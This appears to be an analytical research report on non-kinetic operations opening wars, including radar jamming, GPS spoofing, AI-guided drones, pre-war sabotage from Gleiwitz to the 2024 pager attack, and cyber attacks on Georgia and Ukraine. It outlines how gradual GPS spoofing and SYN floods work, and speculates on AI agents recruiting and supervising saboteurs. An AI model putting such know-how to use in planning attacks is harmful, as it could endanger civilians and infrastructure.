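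The American-led coalition opened the 1991 war against Iraq with gunfire. At 2:38 a.m. Baghdad time on 17 January, US Army helicopters destroyed two early-warning radar sites near the Saudi border with missiles and rockets. Strike aircraft flew through the resulting gap in Iraq's radar coverage. Stealth aircraft, which needed the gap least, bombed air-defence and communications centres, including a telephone exchange in Baghdad at about 3 a.m.

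Aircraft equipped for jamming supported the raids that followed. The coalition also sent drones and decoys towards Baghdad, much as Israel had done in 1982, and Iraqi crews turned on their radars to track them. Other aircraft were waiting with missiles that home in on radar signals. Iraqi crews then risked being killed if they kept transmitting, but they could not track aircraft with their radars off.

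Many Iraqi crews switched off their radars. *Objective 3.10* describes American aircrews who said "Magnum", the code word for launching a radar-homing missile, over the radio whenever a radar came on. The radar would usually go quiet even though nobody had fired. This is an anecdote without figures, but it shows how fear of physical attack can prolong an electronic effect. The jamming covered particular raids, while the destroyed radars and frightened crews left Iraq's defences badly impaired for the rest of the six-week war. Even so, an Iraqi fighter shot down a US Navy jet on the first night, and guns and heat-seeking missiles, which don't need radar, remained dangerous at low altitude.

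Iraq already had warning that war was likely, because the United Nations deadline for leaving Kuwait had passed on 15 January. The opening attack took away its ability to follow the raids and direct its defences. Later air raids, including Israel's on Syria in 2007 and the American raids on Venezuela and Iran in 2026, reportedly combined cyber operations with electronic attack.

### Kyiv, 2022

Russian jamming worked in the first days of the invasion of Ukraine, but Russian forces could not keep it up. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, concluded that traditional jamming gave them a tactical edge in the battle for Kyiv. His conclusion about Russia's cyber attacks in the same period was less firm.

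RUSI researchers who interviewed Ukrainian officers reported that Russian jamming and decoys disrupted Ukrainian air-defence radars north of Kyiv. Ukrainian fighter aircraft had to do much of the defending while the missile batteries moved and recovered. But the jamming also cut the radio links of Russia's own ground troops. After about two days, Russian commanders scaled it back, and Ukraine's missiles became much more effective.

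The radio formula above suggests why this happened. The noise is strongest at the receivers closest to the jammer, and when a jammer travels with an advancing column, those receivers often belong to its own side. An army can avoid the problem by allotting frequencies and times so that its jammers leave its own channels clear. That takes planning and disciplined radio use, and the Russian force had little of either. Many units learned they were going to war only shortly before it began, and some resorted to civilian radios.

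Jammers are also bulky equipment that can fall into enemy hands. Retreating Russian soldiers left the main part of a Krasukha-4, one of Russia's most sophisticated systems, under branches. The Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare* says the Krasukha-4 was mainly for jamming radars on aircraft and satellites. Ukraine and its partners could then take the captured system apart and look for ways to counter it.

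### False positions at sea and in the air

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the signal is faint. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a receiver on the ground picks up roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts from each. A transmitter of a few watts can drown that out over a wide area if nothing blocks its path.

Spoofing takes more skill than jamming. A receiver works out its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Three would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, and the fourth lets it correct for its clock error. The signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so tiny timing errors move the calculated position a long way. A careful spoofer first transmits copies that match the real signals, then raises their power until the receiver follows the copies. It then gradually shifts their timing, so that the calculated position drifts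 away from the true one without a sudden jump. A cruder spoofer broadcasts one false position, and every ship nearby appears to jump to the same spot. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate, although an enemy can still jam them.

Large ships continuously broadcast their identity and location through the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes the location from satellite navigation. When a ship's receiver calculates a false position, the ship also appears in the wrong place on other AIS users' screens.

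CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* reports that unattributed interference in the Gulf during the Iran war disrupted more than 1,100 ships in Iranian, Emirati, Qatari and Omani waters. It dates the interference to after the strikes of 28 February, so the count is not evidence that interference gave warning of them.

Even if the interference had begun earlier, it would have been hard to interpret. A country planning an attack may jam satellite navigation to confuse the defence, but a country that fears an attack may jam it to throw off incoming missiles and drones. Several governments around the Gulf had reason to fear an attack. Such interference is decent evidence that somebody expects weapons to be in the air, but it does little to show who will fire first.

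Pilots and ships' crews around the Baltic have faced interference for years. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of it from aircraft in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733, or about three a day, in 2025 up to late August. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month in 2024 because the approach there relied on GPS. Governments in the region trace most of the interference to Russian territory, including Kaliningrad and the area around Saint Petersburg. Protecting bases and ports from Ukrainian drones is a plausible motive for much of it, and harassing neighbours may be another.

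No war between Russia and a Baltic state followed. Anyone who treated jamming there as a sign of imminent attack would have raised a false alarm nearly every day. A sharp change from the usual pattern, such as interference that appears in a new area or suddenly affects military frequencies too, might still be a warning sign.

### Drones that need no radio link

An ordinary attack drone uses satellite navigation to find its position, one radio link to receive commands and another to send video to its pilot. A jammer can block any of these signals, and the command link is weakest as the drone closes in on its target, when the pilot most needs it.

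Suppose a jammer sits beside the target, 10 kilometres from the pilot, with ten times the pilot's effective transmitting power. Halfway to the target, the drone receives a signal one tenth as strong as the noise, which a well-designed link may survive. At 500 metres from the target, that ratio falls to about 0.0003, some 360 times lower. Many drones therefore lose contact in the last few seconds of flight.

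Onboard AI can then take over. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software tracks the target on camera and steers the drone into it. More advanced software compares the ground below with stored maps to navigate without satellites. The most autonomous drones also search for targets and choose among them. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one such Russian drone, the V2U, which carried a small Nvidia computer to analyse its camera images.

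Kateryna Bondar, a researcher who studies Ukraine's military use of AI, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figure doesn't come from a controlled trial, and the gain must vary with the weather, the target and the amount of jamming. But demand for the equipment suggests that the benefit is real. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases had switched to AI guidance after losing their signal.

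AI is only one answer to jamming. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot block the commands and video it carries, but the fibre limits range and can snag or break. AI-guided drones have no tether, but fog, smoke, darkness and decoys can defeat their cameras, and map-matching is little use over open water, which would matter in a war over Taiwan.

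Jamming will probably remain useful against radars, command radios and the many cheap drones that still need a pilot, but relying on it to stop the first wave of an attack is increasingly risky. Drones that navigate and aim by camera can also fly in radio silence. Listening posts then have no signals to intercept, so defenders depend more on radar, microphones and lookouts.

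## Sabotage and staged pretexts prepared before the first attack

Unlike jamming, which can be done from outside the enemy's border, sabotage requires crossing it before the war starts. The usual method has changed little since 1939. An attacker puts people or devices inside the target country, keeps them idle for days or years, and triggers them with a signal a few hours before the first attack or during it. Waiting is risky because each extra day gives someone another chance to notice them.

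### Gleiwitz, 1939

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small SS group posing as Poles seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. Germany invaded Poland before dawn the next day. TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident* calls the raid the most notable of several attacks that the Nazis staged to give Hitler a pretext.

Most of the details come from *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, a sworn statement that the leader of the party made in November 1945. Naujocks said that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, gave him the order around 10 August. He waited in Gleiwitz for a fortnight with five or six men. At noon on 31 August, Heydrich telephoned the code word for an attack at eight that evening. The men were to hold the station long enough for a Polish speaker to broadcast a call to fight the Germans. The Gestapo delivered a prisoner, code-named "Canned Goods", for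 them to leave at the scene as a dead attacker.

The biographical article *Alfred Naujocks* points out that nobody else has described what he personally did that night. The researcher Jak Mallmann Showell suspects that Naujocks made up his account to get better treatment from the Allies. The wider plot has better support, since Erwin Lahousen, a German military intelligence officer, confirmed supplying the Polish uniforms.

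The non-kinetic parts of the raid were the impersonation and the broadcast, which persuaded few people abroad. On 1 September, Hitler complained to the Reichstag about Polish border attacks, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days later.

Another German team had already attacked by mistake. Hitler first set the invasion for 26 August and called it off the evening before. The cancellation did not reach a group waiting to seize a railway tunnel at the Jablunkov Pass, so its men attacked the nearby station that night and withdrew. German officers explained the raid away as the act of a madman. Poland had seen part of the invasion plan carried out six days early, but border incidents were so common that summer that the raid did not reveal when the invasion would come.

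### The Soviet border, 1941

In June 1941 the Red Army sent most of its orders by telephone and telegraph, largely over wires strung on poles. A man with cutters could cut a line anywhere, and a repair crew then had to travel along it to find the break. The timing made such breaks more harmful, because shortly after midnight on 22 June Moscow sent its border commands a warning that Germany might attack. Staffs had to decode the warning and pass it down, and many units had not received it when German guns opened fire soon after 3 a.m.

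World War Two Daily's *June 22, 1941* (2018) describes German saboteurs crossing the border after dark on the 21st to secure bridges and disable fortifications. 20th Century Wars' *June 22, 1941* adds that German teams and local anti-Soviet militants cut Red Army communication lines. Both are popular summaries. The claim that lines failed along the whole front before dawn rests largely on memoirs, especially those of Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, who blamed German agents and sabotage groups. He may well have been right about many places, but he had reason to stress sabotage because his army had been caught unprepared.

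In *German disruption of Soviet Command, Control and Communications in Barbarossa, 1941* (1983), Stolfi, Ratley and O'Neill found that the Germans shattered Soviet command and communications in the opening stages of the offensive. By then bombers were hitting communications centres and tanks were overrunning headquarters, so nobody can say how much of the damage was due to a few men cutting wires.

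### Kabul, 1979

The Soviet Union had much better access in Afghanistan, because President Hafizullah Amin, whom it meant to kill, kept asking it for troops. Grau's *The Take-Down of Kabul* describes how Soviet advisers worked throughout the Afghan army, down to battalion level. A Soviet battalion of about 520 men, recruited in Central Asia and dressed in Afghan uniforms, helped guard Amin's palace.

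On 25 December 1979 Soviet transport aircraft began landing paratroopers at Kabul and Bagram. Soviet advisers attached to the Afghan air defences had taken control of the weapons and ammunition stores and disabled some guns by removing the sights or locking them. Over 47 hours, 343 flights arrived unopposed. The Soviet air force had needed jamming and chaff to protect its airlift into Czechoslovakia in 1968, but the advisers' access to the guns made those measures unnecessary in Kabul.

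Two days later a KGB team blew up the underground shaft that held Kabul's international telephone cables and the lines between its military units. According to the team's commander, Aleksei Polyakov, an interpreter distracted a guard with a cigarette while the others cut a padlock and lowered a rucksack of explosives with a 15-minute timer into the shaft. They also threw in a tear-gas grenade to hinder repairs. The explosion, at 7:30 p.m., was the signal to attack thirteen sites across the city, but shooting had broken out early at the palace and the assault there was already under way.

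V. G. Salkin, a Soviet adviser with an Afghan tank brigade, recalled that the brigade had a battalion ready to move into the city and was waiting for orders. With the telephones out, the commander could not reach headquarters. Another adviser suggested that he check his own wires, which took about half an hour. Soviet armoured vehicles then surrounded the building, a Soviet captain said the tanks would not be welcome in the city, and the battalion stayed where it was.

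Both stories rest on the memories of Soviet participants, and the times don't quite match. Salkin recalled that the telephones were dead by 7 p.m., half an hour before the explosion, so either he misremembered or somebody had cut another line first. The poisoning of Amin at lunch that day also has an Afghan witness, his interior minister, who described the scene to Bezhan (2019) in *Poisonings, Assassination, And A Coup*. The KGB had kept its plan secret even from Soviet army doctors, who revived the president. Soviet troops stormed the palace that evening, and he died there.

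### Hezbollah's pagers and radios, 2024

The pagers that exploded in September 2024 took years to prepare. Hezbollah's leaders had bought them because Israel could track mobile phones. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and used front companies to conceal who was selling the pagers. Two former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the American programme 60 Minutes that Hezbollah had about 5,000 of the pagers by September 2024. They said Hezbollah had also bought more than 16,000 booby-trapped walkie-talkies, in an operation that began about ten years earlier. The two men spoke in disguise and after a success, so their figures are hard to check, but Israel's prime minister had already acknowledged the pager attack.

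The pagers exploded on 17 September and the walkie-talkies the next day. Officials told the news site Axios that Israel had meant to save the pagers for the start of an all-out war, but used them early because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the sabotage. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily on 23 September and launched a ground invasion about a week later. Israel and Hezbollah had been exchanging fire since October 2023, so the attack opened a new stage of an existing war.

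The non-kinetic parts were the deception and the radio message that set off the pagers. The attack also isolated Hezbollah's members from one another, because even those whose devices still worked had good reason to throw them away.

### Drones hidden inside Iran, 2025

Israel opened its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 partly with drones that were already inside the country. It had spent months smuggling in parts for hundreds of small explosive drones in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to *How Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts to Strike Iran From Within* (Lieber and Dowell, 2025). Ynet's *In suitcases and trucks* reports that agents in Iran assembled the drones and passed them to teams whose leaders had trained in a third country. The teams waited near air-defence batteries and missile sites. When the Israeli air force struck, some teams disabled air defences while others attacked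 missile launchers and the trucks that carried missiles.

A former intelligence officer told Euronews (2025) that Mossad and the Israeli military had worked on the groundwork for at least three years. Most of this account comes from anonymous officials on the winning side, and some of it was public almost immediately. *Revealed* (Shoval, 2025) described commando teams and a secret drone base on the day of the attack. Such publicity can also serve the attacker by making the target government suspect its own drivers, warehouses and officials. The basic claim is still credible, because Al Jazeera's *How Israel launched attacks from inside Iran to sow chaos during war* also found signs that Israel had used many small drones of this type.

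Until the morning of 13 June the operation was non-kinetic, consisting of smuggling, commercial cover and recruitment. The attack itself was physical, but like the jamming over the Bekaa Valley in 1982, it was meant to stop air defences from working while aircraft were on their way.

### Sabotage in Europe without a new war

Saboteurs have struck repeatedly in Europe since 2024, but no war between Russia and NATO has followed. In July 2024 parcels containing electric massagers and a magnesium-based incendiary caught fire at freight depots in Leipzig, in Birmingham and near Warsaw. Polish prosecutors said the senders were testing a route for parcels to the United States and Canada. In November 2025 an explosive charge damaged the railway from Warsaw towards Ukraine. It caused no casualties, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the bombers had probably meant to destroy a train, according to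 CNN's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026). German authorities later detained two Belarusians on suspicion of planning arson near a railway and a power line, according to Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia’s Sabotage Campaign in Europe* (2026).

Russia denies responsibility, and others carried out some of the attacks. After arsonists cut power to about 50,000 customers in Berlin in September 2025, anarchists claimed the attack in a letter.

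Counts of sabotage vary widely between sources. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites the risk firm Dragonfly, which recorded more than 800 incidents potentially linked to Russia between the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and August 2026. Stray military drones made up over a third of the recent incidents. A Dutch think-tank counted 151 operations from 2022 to early 2026, according to *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes a count of only four cases of actual or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think-tank, now lists 55 incidents for the five months from November 2024 to March 2025.

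The trend within a single count is more informative. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) gives the IISS figures for the twelve months to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7% to 16%, which implies that total incidents, including those other than sabotage, fell from about 100 to about 90. Russia's services seem to be carrying out slightly fewer operations overall but more that could kill people.

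Most of the attackers are unskilled people, often criminals, whom Russian intelligence recruits online. A smaller group can build bombs, and trained Russian officers handle the most important targets themselves. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than 10% since 2024. The campaign has not achieved its main aim, since European governments have kept arming Ukraine and raised their own defence spending.

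### Harassment, rehearsal or preparation

Suppose a man sets fire to a cabinet of railway signalling equipment. His employer may want to hold up a shipment and frighten the public, to time the repair crews, or to find out which cabinet would stop the most trains in a war. The damage would look the same to the police in each case. Questioning the man may not help, because some recruits don't know what the job is for or what is in the parcels they carry. The employer may not have decided between harassment and preparation for war, since a parcel route that worked for harassment in peacetime would also work on the first day of a war.

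Specialists disagree about the whole European campaign for similar reasons. Odessa Journal summarises an IISS warning that Russia treats sabotage as long-term preparation for a possible military confrontation with NATO. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* argues instead that Moscow relies on such attacks because its conventional forces are wearing out. The incidents fit both readings, and also a third, that Russia is simply trying to make supporting Ukraine harder. The evidence is strongest for the third, because the targets cluster along the supply routes in Poland and Germany, but NATO would also need those routes in a war with Russia.

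American analysts faced this problem in 1979. They knew that Soviet soldiers had moved into Bagram air base and that the general who had led the invasion of Czechoslovakia was touring Afghanistan. They also saw a Soviet airborne division prepare to move in August and September, but it returned to its barracks in early October. The CIA's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* shows that most of them took the preparations as support for the Afghan government against rebels and thought a large intervention unlikely. A formal alert on 14 September warned that Moscow might send troops to save the regime. The December alert came after the intervention had begun. Amin, who had far better access to the Soviet units than any analyst in Washington, thought they had come to protect him.

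The Soviet battalion at the palace also deliberately got the guards used to its activity. Participants recalled that for two days it fired flares at night and ran its engines, telling the guards that this was routine training. Eventually the guards complained only that the noise disturbed Amin's sleep. Frequent sabotage in Europe could similarly get police and the public used to it, whether or not anyone in Moscow intends that.

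Preparation for a war has to stay hidden, so secrecy can help a defender distinguish it from harassment, which has to be visible to work. A cache of drones beside an air-defence battery is therefore more alarming than a warehouse fire. But finding a cache is not conclusive, since police who stop an ordinary arson plot early will also find only unused materials.

### What AI could supply

Sabotage before a war requires access, secrecy, patience and people willing to act. We can only infer from past operations how far AI could supply these, because there is little public evidence yet of AI being used in physical sabotage.

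AI would probably help most with recruiting and supervising saboteurs. A human handler can manage only a few strangers online, but AI agents could talk to thousands of candidates in their own languages, check photographs of finished jobs and arrange payment. Clearer instructions from AI might also make some unskilled recruits more dangerous. The recruits would still be unreliable, and an offer sent to thousands of people will reach some who report it. Police in the Baltic states made 89 arrests over 100 incidents between 2022 and August 2026, according to Dragonfly's figures in Cole.

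Machines can also replace the person who pulls the trigger. Iranian authorities said the killers of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 used remote-controlled, AI-guided equipment, and Israeli media reported that Mossad had smuggled in a one-tonne gun in pieces. Drones that aim by camera could attack from a hiding place with no pilot nearby. Somebody would still have to bring the weapon in and set it up, but that person need not know what it is. The drivers who carried Ukraine's drones towards Russian airbases in June 2025 apparently didn't know what they were transporting.

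Physical access is harder to automate. AI could write the websites and correspondence of a front company like those behind the pagers, and a forged recording could replace the captured transmitter at Gleiwitz, but AI cannot carry a suitcase across a border. An attacker sabotaging a rival's AI data centre would likewise need a technician with a pass, or a tampered part in a delivery.

Using AI agents could make an operation easier or harder to keep secret. Fewer people need to know the plan, but the agents leave records on computers, and if the model belongs to a foreign company, that company holds some of those records. A state can avoid this by running a model on its own machines. AI matters least for the requirement of patience, since states have already kept such operations going for a decade without it, and better software doesn't stop batteries and explosives from deteriorating.

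If this is right, AI will at first make sabotage more common rather than more sophisticated. That would still help a state preparing for war, because investigators would have more fires to explain and less time to look for weapons nobody has used yet.

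## Cyber attacks timed to ground invasions: Georgia 2008 and Ukraine 2022

Hackers can attack from their own country, while saboteurs have to get people or devices across a border before a war starts. The best-documented cyber attacks to accompany a ground invasion came with Russia's invasions of Georgia in August 2008 and Ukraine in February 2022. In 2008, volunteers and criminal networks flooded Georgian websites with traffic. In 2022, hackers destroyed data on Ukrainian government networks they had secretly entered beforehand, and an attack on the morning of the invasion disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems.

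### Georgia in July and August 2008

The first attack hit the website of Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, early on Saturday 19 July 2008. Many accounts give the date as 20 July, when the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that tracks malicious internet traffic, published a notice about it. According to the notice, reprinted in the Georgian government's *Russian Cyberwar on Georgia* (2008), a control server in the United States was directing a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send the site three kinds of junk traffic at once. The site was down for more than 24 hours. The control server had come online only a few weeks earlier, and Shadowserver had not seen it attack anyone else. Russian criminals often used the server's software, and some of the traffic carried the misspelt message "win+love+in+Rusia".

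Hollis (2011), in *Cyberwar Case Study*, suggests that the July attack was a rehearsal for August. It may have been, but nobody could have known that in July, when countries that quarrelled with Russia had come to expect such attacks. Three weeks earlier, hackers had defaced about 300 Lithuanian websites after Lithuania's parliament banned the public display of Soviet symbols, and no war followed either that or the larger attacks on Estonia in 2007.

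Late on 7 August, Georgian troops began shelling Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russian forces entered the region in strength on 8 August. Accounts differ on when the main cyber attack began. The Georgian government said outsiders took control of many of its servers late on 7 August. The Jamestown Foundation, relying on Shadowserver's records, puts the first concerted attack at 2 p.m. GMT (6 p.m. in Tbilisi) on 8 August. By then Russian tanks were already driving through the tunnel into South Ossetia. If Shadowserver's timing is right, the main attack came with the invasion and could not have given warning of it.

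By 10 August the floods had disabled most government websites, according to *Georgia's Cyber Left Hook* (2008), an article in the US Army War College's journal. Attackers also defaced some sites. The president's site showed a slideshow that paired photographs of Saakashvili with photographs of Hitler in similar poses. The botnet attacks began to subside around 12 August, when a ceasefire ended most of the fighting. Volunteers continued attacking with a small program distributed on Russian forums. The last large attack, on 27 August, mainly targeted the foreign ministry.

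### What the Georgian attacks achieved

*Understanding Cyberwarfare* (White, 2018) is the source of the figures usually quoted for Georgia. Attackers defaced or blocked 54 news, government and financial websites. The average denial of service lasted 2 hours 15 minutes, and the longest six hours. About 35% of Georgia's internet networks worked less well during the attacks.

The two durations come from Nazario (2008), in *Georgia DDoS Attacks*, a summary of data from the network-security firm Arbor Networks. They measure how long each burst of hostile traffic lasted, not how long the websites were down. A site can be hit by one burst after another, and a crashed server may stay down after the traffic stops. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group that wrote the most detailed study of the campaign, thought the interruptions lasted several days, according to eWeek's *Cyber-attacks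 on Georgia Show Need for International Cooperation, Report States*.

Nazario's data are more useful for showing how strong the floods were. On average they peaked at 211.66 million bits per second, and the largest peaked at 814.33 million. Most of them were "SYN floods", which exploit the way computers open a connection. A visitor's computer sends a short request, and the server replies and reserves a place while it waits for a confirmation. The attacking computers send requests but never confirm, so the reserved places fill up and real visitors cannot connect. If each request takes up 64 bytes, or 512 bits, the average flood at its peak delivered

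211,660,000 / 512 ≈ 413,000 requests per second

A server that could hold 4,000 unfinished connections would fill up in about a hundredth of a second. Countermeasures existed in 2008, but Nazario judged that floods of this size would harm almost any ordinary website.

The 35% figure reflects several causes. The fighting cut cables that Georgia's main internet provider had in the war zone, and Georgia's regulator ordered providers to block most Russian websites. The longest disruption to daily life was also partly Georgia's choice. After attackers targeted the country's largest commercial bank on 9 August, the National Bank told all banks to stop their electronic services, which stayed off for about ten days. The shutdown may have been a sensible precaution, but it lasted far longer than any single flood.

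The attacks had almost no military effect. Members of Georgia's armed forces, government and defence ministry told White in interviews in 2017 that the attacks had added to the chaos without significantly changing military decisions. Only about 10% of Georgians used the internet in 2008, as Ketevan Chincharadze notes in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy.

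White thinks the real purpose was to stop the Georgian government from telling its side of the story while Russia told its own. Nearly all the targets published news or official statements, which fits this view. Even so, the benefit to Russia was small. Georgia's government lost its main websites when it most needed foreign attention, but foreign reporters could still telephone Georgian officials and put them on television. White concludes that Russia failed to persuade other countries of its version of events.

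### How Georgia moved its websites abroad

Georgia first tried to filter out the hostile traffic. *New Study Provides Evidence of Russian Planning of Wartime Cyber-Attack on Georgia* (Nilsson, 2009) reports that the filters failed and that moving websites to foreign servers worked better. A foreign host with more capacity can absorb a flood of traffic that would fill a small country's connections, and can discard the junk before it reaches the website.

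Much of this rescue depended on luck. The Georgian-born owner of Tulip Systems, a web-hosting company in Atlanta, happened to be in Georgia when the war began and offered to help. By 9 August the websites of the president and the defence ministry were moving to the company's servers. The foreign ministry opened a page on Blogger, Google's free blogging service, and Estonia hosted its main website. The Polish president's office published Georgian statements on its own site.

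The attackers followed the websites to Atlanta and flooded Tulip's servers too. The company told the FBI about the attacks, but apparently nobody had asked the US government for permission to host a warring country's websites. *Georgia's Cyber Left Hook* argues that this could have endangered American neutrality, because the Hague Convention of 1907 restricts what a warring state may set up on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. That argument is uncertain because the convention was written for telegraph stations and is hard to apply to web hosting. Within two days, private companies had taken part in a war's communications before any government had decided whether they should. The same thing happened in Ukraine on a much larger scale.

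### Who attacked Georgia

The US Cyber Consequences Unit concluded that the attackers were civilians, mostly in Russia, recruited by organisers on internet forums. According to Nilsson's summary, criminal botnets opened the campaign, and websites then gave volunteers attack tools and a list of targets. The tools required little technical knowledge. One journalist who tried the process found he could have joined the attack in less than an hour.

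The argument for Russian official involvement is that the organisers knew about Russia's military plans in advance. Resilience's *Cyber-Attack Strategy* (2009) quotes John Bumgarner, the unit's research director, who wrote that the organisers "had advance notice of Russian military intentions" and received tips about the timing of operations during the war. His evidence was that the attackers didn't probe their targets first but immediately used the types of traffic that worked best against each website. They also registered new domain names and put up new sites quickly. Somebody had produced some of the material two years earlier for use against Georgia.

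This is good evidence that the attackers prepared, but they could have done so without advance notice of the invasion. Tension over South Ossetia had been growing for weeks, and Russian hackers were openly discussing attacks on Georgia in July. An organiser who read the news could have drawn up a list of Georgian websites and waited. The attackers didn't need secret information to start on 8 August either, because by then the war was on television.

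Stronger evidence would be a cyber attack on a place that the public did not yet know was about to be hit. Hollis quotes Don Jackson, a researcher at the security firm SecureWorks, who said that floods of traffic had shut down official and news websites in the town of Gori before Russian planes arrived. Jackson asked how the hackers knew that the planes would bomb Gori and not the capital. They might have guessed, because Gori is the nearest large Georgian town to Tskhinvali and had a military base. Jackson's quoted remarks also don't include times for the floods or the bombing.

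Other investigators were more cautious. Nazario wrote on 12 August that Arbor had no data pointing to state sponsorship. Project Grey Goose, a volunteer research effort, searched Russian hacker forums and at first found no sign that state organisations were directing the attacks. But its second report claimed a "strong likelihood" that Russian intelligence services had planned the campaign and used a pro-Kremlin youth group as an intermediary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grey Goose 2 ties Kremlin more closely to Georgia cyber-attacks*. The Russian government denied involvement, although it accepted that individuals "in Russia or elsewhere" might have acted on their own, as CCDCOE's *Georgia-Russia conflict (2008)* records.

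Press reports sometimes went further than the evidence. Route Fifty's *Russian military, organized crime in on cyberattacks against Georgia* (2009) reported that the Cyber Consequences Unit had found that the Russian military cooperated with the attackers. Bumgarner inferred this cooperation from timing and found no sign of direct official participation. Most likely, someone who knew Russian plans tipped off a few organisers, and most of the people who joined in knew nothing about it. White notes that no forensic evidence connects the Russian government to the attacks, and that this is part of the appeal of using volunteers.

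Bumgarner also said that the attackers had made a "political decision" to spare power stations and oil facilities. This is harder to accept, because disrupting a power station takes skills that flooding a website does not. The attackers may have left these targets alone because they could not reach them.

### The pipeline explosion in Turkey

On the night of 5 August 2008, three days before Russia invaded Georgia, an explosion near the Turkish town of Refahiye shut down the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline. The pipeline carries oil from Azerbaijan to the Mediterranean through Georgia and Turkey, bypassing Russia. If hackers working for Russia caused the explosion, it would be the most destructive cyber attack to precede an invasion.

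The claim comes from Bloomberg News' *Mysterious '08 pipeline blast in Turkey opened new cyberwar era*, a December 2014 story based on four anonymous sources. The sources said that hackers got into the pipeline's network through its surveillance cameras, planted malware on the computer that managed the alarms, and then raised the oil pressure by tampering with small industrial computers at valve stations. The hackers supposedly also erased up to 60 hours of video and jammed the backup satellite signal. The control room learned of the explosion 40 minutes later from a guard who saw the flames. A separate infrared camera had recorded two men with laptops near the pipeline some days earlier.

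Robert Lee, a specialist in industrial system security, argued against this account after the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on an internal audit in 2015. According to the audit, the pipeline had no security cameras until the company bought them in response to the explosion. The valve stations had no wireless network. Investigators had also found explosives at the site. If the audit is right, the hackers could not have got in the way this account describes.

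The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that had bombed pipelines before, claimed responsibility for the explosion within days. In *PKK threatens further attacks on Baku-Ceyhan oil-pipeline* (2008), a PKK commander promises more such attacks. Dow Jones' *Cause Of BTC Oil Pipe Explosion Still Unknown* (2008) cites a report in which an unnamed Turkish energy official blamed a terrorist group, probably the PKK. The company that ran the pipeline's Turkish section told Bloomberg that nobody had tampered with its computers.

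The audit is not public, and both the operator and the Turkish government had reasons to deny a security failure. Bloomberg's sources also said American intelligence thought the PKK might have agreed in advance to claim responsibility. But no one has published technical evidence of a hack, such as malicious software or network logs. An ordinary bomb is by far the better explanation, because it accounts for the explosives and the claim of responsibility without relying on the missing cameras or a secret deal.

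Russian aircraft dropped bombs close to the pipeline in Georgia during the war, which may have made the Turkish explosion look like part of a plan. But even the bombs are doubtful evidence of a plan. Eurasianet's *U.S. Intelligence* quotes an American diplomatic cable reporting that none of the embassy's contacts believed Russia had targeted the pipeline. They reasoned that Russia would have kept bombing until it hit the pipeline if that had been its aim, and that destroying it would have alienated Azerbaijan.

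People have kept using Bloomberg's story of a cyber attack on the BTC pipeline, although the evidence for it has not held up. Lee notes that people cited it in 2015 to suggest that hackers might have caused a large power cut in Turkey. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study BTC Reliability* (2025) lists the techniques in a "BTC pipeline cyber attack scenario". Engineers can learn from a scenario whether or not it happened, and Lee and two colleagues also used the story for that purpose, but it doesn't belong in a list of cyber attacks that opened wars.

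### Ukraine before the invasion

Ukraine had eight years of experience with Russian cyber attacks before the 2022 invasion. Russian hackers attacked its government networks around the seizure of Crimea in 2014, and in December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers by breaking into three regional electricity companies. Technicians restored power within hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, data-destroying malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world.

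The attacks that led up to the invasion began on the night of 13 January 2022, when hackers hit about 70 government websites. They replaced some of the pages with a message in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish that told readers to "be afraid and expect the worst". Most of the sites were back within a day or so. A more serious attack, which got less publicity, was happening at the same time. Microsoft found a wiper, which it named WhisperGate, on dozens of computers at Ukrainian government bodies, charities and technology firms. WhisperGate overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts up, and then corrupted files. It showed victims a ransom demand but had no means of restoring their data.

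The WhisperGate cyber attack hit Ukraine in January 2022, six weeks before the invasion. At the time, an observer could reasonably have read it as intimidation during a diplomatic crisis, as a test, or as preparation for war. In 2024, American prosecutors charged five Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

On 15 February 2022, denial-of-service attacks hit the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry, its armed forces and two of its biggest banks. Some customers could not use online banking for several hours, and others received text messages falsely claiming that cash machines had stopped working. The attack did little lasting harm and was probably meant mainly to frighten bank customers. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence three days later, which was unusually fast.

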